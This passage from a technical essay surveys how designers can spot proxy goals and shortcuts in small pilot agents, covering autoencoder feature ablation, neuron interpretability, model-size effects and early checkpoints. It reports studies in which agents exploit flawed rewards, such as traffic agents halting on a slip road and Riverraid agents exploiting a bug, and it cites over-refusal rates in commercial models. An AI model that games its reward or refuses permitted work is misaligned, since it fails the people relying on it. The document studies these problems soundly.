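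SHIFT also depended on general text. The passages Marks and colleagues read came from a broad collection of documents, in which many women are not nurses, and the autoencoders had trained on the same collection. Pythia-70M had also learned from general text, so it could form separate features for gender and nursing before anyone built the classifier. Only the final linear layer learned from data in which the two coincided.

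An agent that learns CoinRun from scratch has no such background. Its network and the autoencoder would both be trained on levels with the coin at the end, and the examples used for labelling would come from those levels too. Similarly, a careful person who saw only training mazes would have judged channel 121 of the maze agent relevant and kept it. The designer could train the autoencoder on frames from more varied levels without needing rewards or labels, but someone would first have to think of the right way to vary the levels.

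SHIFT could miss a constant tendency to move right, just as attribution does. The autoencoder can store this tendency in the constant $b$, which isn't a feature, so setting every feature to zero would leave it in place.

### Replacing the person with a language model

Reading 67 features by hand is manageable, but doing so for each of hundreds of autoencoders is too slow. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead. For each feature, the model received the five passages where the feature was strongest and the five words the feature promoted most, then rated the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4.

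The researchers refined the instructions by comparing the language model's ratings with their own on 60 examples. With the final instructions, agreement measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. This is only moderate, and the model tended to give a zero to features that were related to the concept.

Their purpose was to grade autoencoders, using the share of the possible improvement that each one achieves:

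$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{original}}}$$

The three quantities are the classifier's accuracy after ablation, its accuracy before ablation, and the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. With the original SHIFT figures, $S$ would be $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9)$, or about 0.86. Removing neurons chosen with gender labels would give an $S$ of about 0.44.

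Karvonen and colleagues applied the test to Pythia-70M and the much larger Gemma-2-2B, using biographies and product reviews. Newer autoencoder designs did better than the standard one, and a single autoencoder could be enough where Marks and colleagues had used many. On average, an autoencoder reached 85% of its final score in the first 10% of its training, so inspecting a pilot agent may take little compute.

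They also tried a version with no judge, which selects the features that matter most to a classifier trained on the spurious signal. It takes seconds and was a good substitute for grading, but it requires labels for the spurious signal, so it can't find an unknown proxy. The version with a judge can in principle find one, because the language model only has to decide whether a feature relates to the intended concept.

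### Doubts about the features

A feature that seems readable may still not be something the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%.

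Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common ones. This matters for proxies that appear only briefly, like the wall at the end of a CoinRun level. The artificial features also occurred independently of one another, so the test did not include the harder case of a coin and a wall that always appear together.

Korznikov and colleagues then used real language models to compare ordinary, fully trained autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for readability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on whether a single feature could identify a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on whether edits to features changed one fact and left others alone.

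The restriction still left training plenty of room to change the directions. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction $u$. A direction at that limit is $0.8u + 0.6w$, where $w$ is a perpendicular direction that training can choose freely. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the scores for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of variance reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design. Even so, the frozen versions did better than one might expect from random directions.

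Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. They did not test removing a shortcut from a classifier. The improvement Marks and colleagues measured on balanced data holds even if some of the 55 features don't correspond to natural units of the model. The labels matter more for a pilot agent, because the designer will use them to decide what to vary, and a convincing label on an accidental feature could lead the designer to vary the wrong thing.

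### The argument for reading neurons directly

Others now question whether networks need untangling at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped find some of that evidence and had worked with Hilton on the CoinRun agent. The essay attributes the unreadable late layers of a well-known image network to weak tools and flaws in the network's architecture. In a network with a better architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

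Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Many neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one and expanded from it. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the figures rough, and they depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

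Other recent studies support parts of this view:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, describe its computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to write a short description of what each neuron does. From the description alone, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage or whether the passage was random text. They concede that some neurons really do mix concepts.
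- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

These results seem to contradict Marks and colleagues, who gave up on a version of SHIFT with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. In their ratings, the neurons that mattered most to the biography classifier averaged 36 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 81.5 for autoencoder features. But they used "neuron" for any single number in the model's activations, including the running total that all layers add to. The later claims cover only MLP neurons, mostly in larger models and with better tools for describing neurons. Repeating the biography experiment with MLP neurons and modern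 descriptions would be a fairer comparison.

There is also disagreement about how many neurons a person would have to read. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested in one model raised its loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is a reply to the two works from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata and Tigges work. It measures how many neurons 23 open models need if the same rise in loss is allowed. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The reply does not test the 90% estimate, but inneratom-ai plans to do that next.

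If neurons are readable, designers can inspect a pilot agent without training autoencoders, which takes a lot of computing power. Small networks may also have fewer neurons to read. However, Cammarata reports that smaller versions of the image network had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for cars in general instead of several for different kinds of car. By analogy, a small CoinRun agent might have one neuron for "the end of the level", and the designer couldn't learn from it whether the coin or the wall mattered.

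### Autoencoders on game agents

Most of this evidence comes from language models. Karvonen and colleagues mention tests of autoencoders on models of board games, but those are also language models, trained to predict moves and not with a reward.

*Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) applies sparse autoencoders to an agent trained by reward. The agent is a deep Q-network, which estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Because these estimates determine its actions, it can't have the mismatch between a critic and a separate actor that Langosco and colleagues found in CoinRun. The network learned a simple task, and autoencoders trained on it found a number of readable features. They also contained many dead features, which never become active.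 The most effective networks tended to produce a consistent number of dead features.

DuPlessie suggests that the number of live features that remain may reflect how many the task needs. If so, counting live features could help show whether a pilot agent has trained long enough to be worth inspecting, though one simple task is weak evidence for this.

These findings are about how readable and numerous the features are, and don't establish whether an agent relies on a proxy. It is unclear whether anyone has used an autoencoder to find and ablate a proxy feature in a game agent. The maze experiment on channel 121 was similar, but it used one of the network's own channels instead of an autoencoder feature. Until somebody tries SHIFT on an agent with a known proxy, such as the one that runs past the coin, its success on biographies is only indirect evidence that it would work on such agents.

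### Ablation as a test and as a cure

Ablation can show whether a model relies on a feature, and it can also be a way of changing what the model does. As a test, it can easily give a false negative. Suppose a classifier answers "nurse" when the score

$$s = -1 + 2p + 2n$$

is above zero, where $p$ is 1 if the biography contains a female pronoun and $n$ is 1 if it contains a female name. With both present, $s = 3$. Removing either feature leaves $s = 1$, so the answer doesn't change, and someone who removed them one at a time might conclude that the classifier ignores gender. Removing both gives $s = -1$ and changes the answer.

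Real models seem to have this kind of redundancy. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, and the CoinRun agent still avoided most buzzsaws after Hilton and colleagues edited its weights. So it is better to measure the change in the score than to count changed answers, and to remove related features together, as Marks and colleagues did with their 55.

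A large effect can mislead too, because setting a feature to zero may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Removing other features of similar strength would help show whether the damage is specific to the first one. Even a clean result shows only that the model uses the feature, and researchers still have to judge whether it should.

Ablating spurious features fixes a model only if it has better features to use instead. Pythia-70M had features for nursing and academic work, so the classifier could use those after the gender features were removed. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate. Removing the wall features from such an agent might leave it with no goal rather than make it seek coins. Setting channel 121 to zero was an informative test of the maze agent, but the agent still failed in almost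 half the test mazes.

Checking that the edit worked also requires data that SHIFT itself doesn't need. Marks and colleagues could tell that it had worked because they had biographies of male nurses and female professors. On biographies like those in the training data, the classifier had just become less accurate.

Further training could undo the edit. Marks and colleagues retrained only the linear layer and kept the 55 features at zero, so the classifier could not easily recover them. If a whole agent kept training in the original levels, it could rebuild the proxy from other activations, because the proxy would still earn full reward. In a related result from Part 2 of the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the methods they tested for making language models forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead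 of removing it.

Ablating a spurious feature in the pilot agent does not affect the full run, which starts with new weights. Training in the same levels would reward the same proxy again. Ablation can help the designer decide whether a suspected proxy is worth acting on, but the designer then has to change the training levels.

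## Whether small models learn the same shortcuts as large ones

A proxy found in a pilot agent is a reason to change the training levels only if the full run would have learned the same proxy. A small network trained on the same levels may learn that proxy, or it may learn a simpler one. For example, a small CoinRun agent might just hold down the right arrow and jump at intervals, while a large one steers towards the end wall. A fix for the first habit could leave the second untouched. The small network may also be too weak to learn the proxy that matters. An agent that can't find its way to the keys in Keys and Chests will never show a tendency to collect too many of them.

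Most of the evidence on which of these happens comes from language models and image classifiers.

### Losses that move together

The most encouraging result comes from *Small-to-Large Generalization*, in which Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry compared how models of different sizes respond to changes in training data. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. Six were ordinary collections, such as Wikipedia articles or books, and selection algorithms chose the other four. They then measured each model's loss, meaning how badly it predicts text, on six tests. If data affects small and large models alike, a dataset that gives small models a low loss should also give large models a low loss.

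The losses of a 57-million-parameter model rose and fell closely with those of a 760-million-parameter model, although the small one used 175 times less compute. (The paper's appendix gives 82 million parameters and 85 times less compute for the same comparison, so the exact gap is uncertain.) The smallest models used 370 times less compute than the large model. Their losses still correlated strongly with the large model's on four tests, but less strongly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests. The correlation was usually higher for models closer in size.

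The compute gaps are so large because the small models also trained on less text. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, and the smallest models had about a nineteenth of each. The study therefore doesn't separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of training text.

Khaddaj and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers of two sizes, the larger with 64 times as many parameters. When they removed some of the training pictures, the small and large networks' confidence in the right answer for a given test picture rose or fell together. Each measurement averaged eight networks, which cancels out much of the chance variation between training runs. A designer with a single pilot agent can't average out that variation.

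They also used small language models to choose training text for the large one, which is closer to what a designer does with a pilot. The chosen text worked much better than random text whatever the small model's size, but the benefit began to shrink once the small model's compute fell to about a quarter of the large one's. The gap between the models could therefore be much wider for predicting which dataset is better than for choosing the best possible data.

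### Why agreement in loss is not agreement in features

Two models can respond to data in the same way while relying on different features. Let $q(D)$ measure how well a dataset $D$ prepares a model for some test, and suppose the losses of the two models are

$$L_{\text{small}}(D) = a - b\,q(D), \qquad L_{\text{large}}(D) = c - d\,q(D)$$

with $b$ and $d$ positive. Across datasets, these losses have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever the four constants are and whatever each model does to achieve its loss.

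A small and a large CoinRun agent could each be trained on ten sets of levels that differ in difficulty but always have the coin at the end. Their scores on ordinary levels could then correlate perfectly even if one agent seeks the coin and the other seeks the wall. Only levels with a moved coin would distinguish them, and none of the six language tests was designed to make a particular shortcut fail in that way.

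### The same accidental correlations at three sizes

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested for particular shortcuts in Tülu 3, an open language model with versions of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All three learned to act as assistants from the same example conversations, which contained unintended correlations. For instance, when a prompt included "Write a Python function", the example answers tended to give the code without any introduction.

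To measure a shortcut, the researchers added its triggering feature to prompts that lacked it and counted how much more often the associated behaviour appeared. They compared the three model sizes on the Python shortcut and two others: giving short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian, and using a certain format to solve mathematical problems when the question came with a character's backstory. Every model had learned all three shortcuts. The smallest followed them most consistently, but there was no obvious trend with size.

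This is better evidence for pilot agents than a correlation between losses, because it comes from changing one feature and checking for one behaviour. However, Murray and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter model as their testbed. Their comparison shows that shortcuts found in a smaller model can also appear in larger ones, but if they had started with the largest, they might have found shortcuts that the smallest lacks. An 8-billion-parameter model is also quite capable, so the comparison doesn't cover pilots that are too weak to learn a shortcut.

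*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) similarly reports that accidental associations in training text cause confident errors that persist as models grow.

Results from commercial models are less consistent. Murray and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that made a model behave inappropriately, and kept 75 for each model and type of behaviour. For unjustified refusals, all the prompts worked on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but only 1% worked on the more capable Opus 4.5. For coldly analytical replies to people who needed something else, 12% worked on Haiku, 91% on Sonnet and 39% on Opus. The three models may have trained on different data, so size may not explain these differences. Even so, a prediction about Opus's refusals based on Haiku would have been badly wrong.

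### Shortcuts that small models take and large ones ignore

Researchers can plant shortcuts in training data to compare models on the same data. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) altered three text datasets so that an irrelevant feature correlated with the right label. In one version of the Yelp reviews, for example, higher ratings tended to come with formal wording and lower ratings with casual wording. They trained several models on the altered text, then tested them on text with the correlation reversed.

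The models were BERT, an older language model with about 110 million parameters, and three Llama models with 7, 13 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows how far each model's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell when the correlation was reversed. If a model ignored the shortcut, its score would not fall. The table covers five of the twelve cases, and all the drops are statistically significant.

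| Text and planted shortcut | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews: formal or casual wording | 0.215 | 0.030 | 0.100 | 0.251 |
| Reviews: style of Shakespeare or Hemingway | 0.334 | 0.054 | 0.134 | 0.084 |
| Emotions: phrases such as "to be honest" | 0.337 | 0.084 | 0.023 | 0.191 |
| Emotions: a country or a city | 0.427 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Emotions: style of Shakespeare or Hemingway | 0.451 | 0.313 | 0.340 | 0.367 |

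BERT relied on all of these shortcuts. As a pilot, it would have caught everything in the table that the larger models relied on, but it would also have raised a false alarm about countries and cities, which those models nearly ignored. A false alarm wastes fairly little effort, since the designer only varies something that didn't need varying.

Llama 2 7B would have been a worse pilot for Llama 3 8B than BERT, despite being almost the same size as Llama 3 8B. It barely used the difference between formal and casual wording, while Llama 3 8B relied on that difference more than BERT did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better models notice subtler features, which makes them vulnerable to subtler shortcuts. The two Llama models also had different pretraining data, a problem a designer can avoid by varying only model size. Even within the Llama 2 family, though, the larger model lost more performance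 than the smaller one in three of the five cases and less in the other two.

### When large networks memorize the exceptions

An older result from image classifiers suggests that a small network can appear not to use a shortcut because it is small. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Few of the blond people were men, so gender was a useful shortcut. To discourage it, they gave rare combinations of hair color and gender extra weight in training, so that every combination counted equally.

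The narrowest network got 25.6% of the test pictures wrong in the group where it did worst. Widening the network lowered its average error but raised its error on the worst group above 60%.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by a large network's ability to memorize the exceptions. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer for 950 of 1,000 training pictures and the wrong one for the other 50. The proper feature is harder to read and fails on 10% of each group, or 100 pictures in total. With the two groups weighted equally, the shortcut has an error of 50% and the proper feature 10%, so a small network does better with the proper feature. A large network can reach zero error either way by memorizing the pictures its rule gets wrong. The shortcut leaves it 50 pictures to memorize instead of 100, and Sagawa and colleagues argue that large networks tend towards the solution that needs less memorizing.

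In simulations, the effect appeared only when the exceptions were rare enough and the shortcut was informative enough compared with the proper feature. With equal numbers of ordinary and exceptional examples, larger models did better on the worst group. Without the extra weighting, networks of every size did badly on that group.

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied training without the extra weighting more widely, varying the depth and width of several kinds of image and language model. Larger models did no worse on their worst group, and larger pretrained models sometimes did better. On pictures of land and water birds with misleading backgrounds, the worst-group error was about 18% lower for a network with 152 layers than for one with 18. Models that started from random weights, as most game agents do, neither improved nor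 got worse with size.

These two studies are compatible, and together they suggest that a pilot may be more reliable for finding a proxy than for checking the fix. In the original CoinRun levels the coin is always at the end, so there are no exceptions to memorize. But if the designer moves the coin in 2% of a fixed set of levels and gives those levels extra weight, a small pilot might learn to seek the coin while the full-size agent memorizes the altered levels and keeps heading for the wall. Generating new levels throughout training should reduce this risk, because the agent rarely sees the same level twice.

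### Behaviour that changes abruptly with size

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed reward functions for four simulated tasks and trained reinforcement learning agents on them, increasing the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine, more capable agents earned more of the flawed reward but did worse at what the designer wanted. In four of those five cases, the change came suddenly at a certain size.

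One task was to control cars joining a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the reward measured the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged into the traffic and slowed the other drivers slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This raised the average speed by keeping the motorway traffic moving quickly, but it left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck. Someone who inspected just the small agents would have seen only ordinary merging.

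The reward was wrong here, so this is not goal misgeneralization. Stopping earned more reward than merging, so training pushed any agent that could discover stopping towards it. CoinRun has no such pressure, because reaching the coin and reaching the wall earn the same reward. The merging experiment shows that an agent's behaviour can change abruptly with its size, but it doesn't show how often proxy goals change this way.

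Pan and colleagues saw related effects when they changed other features that a designer might simplify in a pilot. With finer control over acceleration, the traffic agents earned about the same reward but produced worse results for travellers. A pilot with coarser controls could therefore hide a problem too.

Agents with larger networks did not always behave worse. In the Atari game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, but judged them by the ordinary game score. Agents with larger networks usually flew better and scored higher, although some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start.

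### A cheaper maze with the same preference

It is unclear whether anyone has varied the network's size in a game designed to produce goal misgeneralization, such as CoinRun with the coin fixed in place. Brown and Young trained 298 maze agents but compared them by what they had trained on, not by network size. The closest evidence comes from reducing the compute needed to run the game rather than the network.

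In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It picked the gem 89% of the time, so it apparently identified its target by colour instead of shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) rebuilt this experiment with small mazes, no dead ends and pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. Their first agent preferred the yellow gem, as in the original experiment, and so did most of the next 100.

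The two versions may have given the same result partly by luck. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the original game shrinks its picture before passing it to the agent, which made the line disappear in about half the levels they sampled and the gem in only about 20%. Some of the original agent's apparent preference for yellow could have come from not seeing the line. The simplified game removed that problem, so the preference there must have had another cause.

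### Agents that differ only in their random seed

A pilot can also differ from the full run by chance. A training run's random seed sets the network's starting weights and, in these games, the levels it trains on. Langosco and colleagues report that the proxy goals they found were consistent across several seeds, so a single pilot might be enough to reveal a proxy as strong as the one in CoinRun.

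Ramanauskas and Şimşek found much more variation among their 100 agents when they tested them on other pairs of objects. Given a green line and a yellow gem, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. Nearly all still moved through the maze competently.

The reason is that the agent receives the screen as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow combines red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line in either the red or the green grid. On a black background, an agent that uses only the green grid can't distinguish a green line from a yellow one, and can't detect a red line. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and made them choose between a red and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many showed no strong preference. Training didn't favour either grid strongly enough to determine which one an agent would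 use.

This doesn't explain everything. Agents' choices between the red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the gem to the red line. Another batch of agents trained to reach a red line. Because that line shows up in only one grid, Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no goal misgeneralization, but when choosing between a red gem and a yellow line, about half the agents pursued each. The researchers could not explain this result.

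Some preferences were very rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

### How many pilots to train

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of training runs would adopt a certain proxy. If the designer trains $n$ pilots with independent seeds, the probability that none of them adopts it is

$$P(\text{no pilot has the proxy}) = (1-p)^n$$

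If 30% of runs adopt the proxy, the probability that no pilot run adopts it is $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$ with five pilots and $0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$ with ten. Detecting rarer proxies takes far more pilots.

| Share of runs that adopt the proxy | Five pilots all miss it | Ten pilots all miss it | Pilots needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 30% | 0.17 | 0.03 | 9 |
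| 10% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 29 |
| 0.2% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1,497 |

The last row covers a proxy about as rare as the oddest agents among the 512. No designer would train 1,497 pilots to look for it, but the full run is also unlikely to learn it. The important risk is that the full run learns a proxy that every pilot lacks. If 30% of runs learn the proxy, the probability of this is $0.17 \times 0.3$, or about 0.05, with five pilots, and less than 0.01 with ten.

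These figures hold only if the designer always recognizes the proxy when a pilot has it. If inspection succeeds only half the time, independently for each pilot, the effective value of $p$ falls from 0.3 to 0.15. The probability of missing the proxy is then 0.44 with five pilots and 0.20 with ten. A weakness shared by every inspection is worse, because running more pilots doesn't help. For example, if attribution can't show a tendency to move right, it will miss that tendency in all ten agents.

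The calculation assumes that the pilots and the full run have the same probability $p$ of learning a proxy, but a large network may learn one that small networks never do. In that case $p$ is zero for the pilots, and no number of pilots will reveal the proxy. Running more seeds measures how much small agents vary among themselves, but not how they differ from a large one.

A designer who isn't sure whether small networks can learn the proxy can include that doubt in the calculation. Let $u$ be the probability that they can't:

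$$P(\text{no pilot has the proxy}) = u + (1-u)(1-p)^n$$

With $u = 0.2$ and $p = 0.3$, this gives 0.33 for five pilots and 0.22 for ten. It never falls below 0.2, however many pilots are run.

Reducing $u$ means training larger pilots. Ten pilots at 1% of the full run's compute use as much compute as one at 10%, so the designer has to choose between covering more seeds and getting closer to the final size. A reasonable compromise is to train several seeds at the smallest useful size and one or two agents at larger sizes. If the proxy changes between those sizes, the designer knows not to trust the small pilots. If it stays the same, the designer can trust them somewhat more, but behaviour can still change abruptly at a larger size than any tried, as Pan and colleagues' traffic agents show.

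## Whether early checkpoints predict the final proxy

A designer can also reduce the compute needed to train a pilot agent by keeping the full-size network and stopping training early. This avoids missing proxies that only large networks learn, but the agent's goal may change with further training, as it did in Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent. A checkpoint saved at 1% of training is useful only if the proxy has appeared by then and is still there at the end.

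### Simple features come first

Neural networks tend to fit their training data with simple functions (simplicity bias), so they usually learn simple predictive features before complex ones. A shortcut is often simpler than the intended feature, as when a background's colour is easier to detect than a bird's shape, which is a reason to expect shortcuts to show up early.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an extreme case, an artificial dataset in which one simple feature and 249 complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks still separated the classes perfectly with all the complex features scrambled, but their performance fell to chance with only the simple one scrambled.

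Which features count as simple depends partly on the network. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, point to evidence that the simplicity bias is already present in untrained networks and depends heavily on the ReLU activation function, although many researchers attribute it to gradient descent. When they replaced ReLU with activation functions learned for a particular dataset, they could steer networks towards different image features. A pilot with a different architecture from the full run might therefore favour a different shortcut, even on the same levels.

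### Finding a shortcut after one or two epochs

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, proved that a shortcut can become visible in a network's output very early. They treat each training example as the sum of a core feature $v_c$ that defines its class, a spurious feature $v_s$ such as a background, and random noise. At first, a two-layer network behaves almost like a linear model, and each feature's contribution to the output grows steadily. The contributions are in the proportion

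$$\text{core} : \text{spurious} \;=\; \lVert v_c \rVert^2\, n_c \;:\; \lVert v_s \rVert^2\,(n_{c,s} - n_{c',s})$$

where $n_c$ is the number of examples in the class, $n_{c,s}$ is the number of those with the spurious feature, and $n_{c',s}$ is the number of examples in the other class that have it.

Suppose there are 500 pictures of insects, 475 on leaves and 25 on mud, and 500 pictures of frogs, 475 on mud and 25 on leaves. Suppose also that the background features are twice as strong as the core features. If an insect's body contributes 1 towards the answer "insect", a leaf contributes $4 \times 450/500 = 3.6$ and mud contributes −3.6. The output is then 4.6 for an insect on a leaf and −2.6 for an insect on mud, so the outputs for insects fall into two groups.

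A little later in training, noise becomes important. Yang and colleagues define a feature's noise-to-signal ratio $R$ as its variation between examples divided by its strength, with $R_s$ for the shortcut and $R_c$ for the core feature. If the classes are balanced and exceptions to the shortcut are rare, the core feature contributes at most about $\sqrt{2}\,R_s/R_c$ to the output on ordinary examples, where the target is 1 or −1. With a ratio of 0.02 for leaves and 0.2 for insect bodies, that limit is about 0.14, so the leaf supplies nearly all of the output. They argue that the shortcut then persists because it already gives almost no error on most of the examples.

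Their method, SPARE (short for "separate early and resample"), has three steps:

1. Train the network for one or two epochs, meaning passes through the data.
2. Within each class, group the examples by the network's output.
3. Train the network while sampling examples from small groups more often. With groups of 950 and 50, full balancing makes each example in the small group 19 times as likely to be drawn.

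The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group in each of four image datasets. The third column gives the best earlier method that did not use group labels for training.

| Images and shortcut | Ordinary training | Best earlier method | SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits: colour | 0.0% | 77.4% | 83.0% |
| Land and water birds: background | 62.6% | 88.5% | 91.6% |
| Hair colour: gender | 47.7% | 88.8% | 90.3% |
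| City and country cars: background and nearby object | 28.4% | 55.8% | 76.9% |

On the last three datasets, average accuracy was 1 to 4 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. Yang and colleagues chose when to stop the first step using validation images with group labels, which a designer looking for an unknown proxy wouldn't have.

They also tried SPARE without such labels, on a set of photographs with no known shortcuts and a network that started from random weights. They looked at the groups after epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. The network misclassified many frogs as insects, and by epoch 8 the insect pictures had split into those with a green leaf and those without. An ordinarily trained network still relied on the leaf at the end of training. A designer would hope for this result from a pilot, but it covers only one shortcut, and the researchers still had to recognize it by eye.

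SPARE can't find a shortcut that has no exceptions. Even in the digit dataset, 0.5% of the examples had an unusual colour, and those examples formed the small groups. The original CoinRun levels have no exceptions, so there is no second group to find at any point in training.

### A proof that the shortcut wins, and when it stops winning

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a task in which the intended rule is harder than the shortcut. Each input is a long list of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ (the XOR rule), so neither number predicts the label alone. The shortcut is the third number, which equals the label except in a small fraction $\lambda$ of examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

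Both layers of a two-layer ReLU network were trained together, on fresh examples at every step. The proof assumes a long input, small starting weights, a small learning rate, large batches and very rare exceptions, with the fraction $\lambda$ shrinking towards zero as the input gets longer. Under these assumptions, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions, even after enough training that it would have learned XOR if the shortcut had been absent.

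In the proof, the shortcut first grows exponentially and soon determines almost every prediction. Its growth then slows because the network classifies the ordinary examples confidently, so they produce little error. For the same reason, those examples do little to help the network learn the XOR rule.

The outcome changes if exceptions are more common. In simulations with 100 input numbers and a large enough $\lambda$, some neurons began to learn the XOR rule after about 500 steps, and the rule eventually overtook the shortcut. An early checkpoint would have shown a shortcut that the finished network no longer depended on. LaBonte and Muthukumar derive an approximate crossing time for a single idealized neuron. After the shortcut has levelled off, the number of further steps is

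$$t^* = \frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma}/s_0)}{2\eta\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

where $s_0$ is the initial strength of the XOR rule in the neuron and $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $s_0 = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the crossing takes about 250 steps if 10% of examples are exceptions, 1,200 steps if 1% are, and 8,100 steps if 0.1% are. As exceptions disappear altogether, the time grows without limit.

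These numbers come from a simplified calculation, but they suggest that an early checkpoint is trustworthy when the proxy never reduces reward in training, as in CoinRun, because longer training is unlikely to remove it. Once the designer has moved the coin in a few levels, an early checkpoint may still show the old proxy even though longer training would remove it, and the designer could wrongly conclude that the fix had failed.

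A network may keep a shortcut feature even after it stops relying on the shortcut. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that networks learned core and spurious features in separate subnetworks and kept the spurious ones after fully learning the core ones. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations showed the same split. *Complexity Matters* also found that the two kinds are not always learned in separate phases, which is a problem for methods that assume the shortcut is learned first. A designer who finds a wall feature in a late checkpoint still has to test whether the agent uses it.

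### A more complex proxy can arrive later

More training can also replace the intended feature with a proxy. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A model $p$ costs a fixed number of bits $L(p)$ to describe, plus some extra bits $D(p)$ for each of $N$ examples that it predicts imperfectly:

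$$\text{total cost} = L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

As $N$ grows, accuracy becomes more important than simplicity. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits plus 0.5 per example, the intended rule takes 1,000 bits plus 0.1 per example, and a complicated proxy takes 10,000 bits and predicts perfectly. The shortcut takes the fewest bits below 2,250 examples, the intended rule from there to 90,000, and the complicated proxy beyond that. A pilot trained on 10,000 examples would learn the intended rule, but a full run on a million would learn the complicated proxy.

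Marty and colleagues tested this on real networks using altered pictures of handwritten digits. The task was to tell whether a digit was below or above 5, and each picture had a colour and a small watermark at its edge that could help predict the answer. Colour was easy to use but less reliable than shape. The watermarks were highly predictive, but the network had to memorize many patterns to use them. The networks relied on features in the order that the compression theory predicted.

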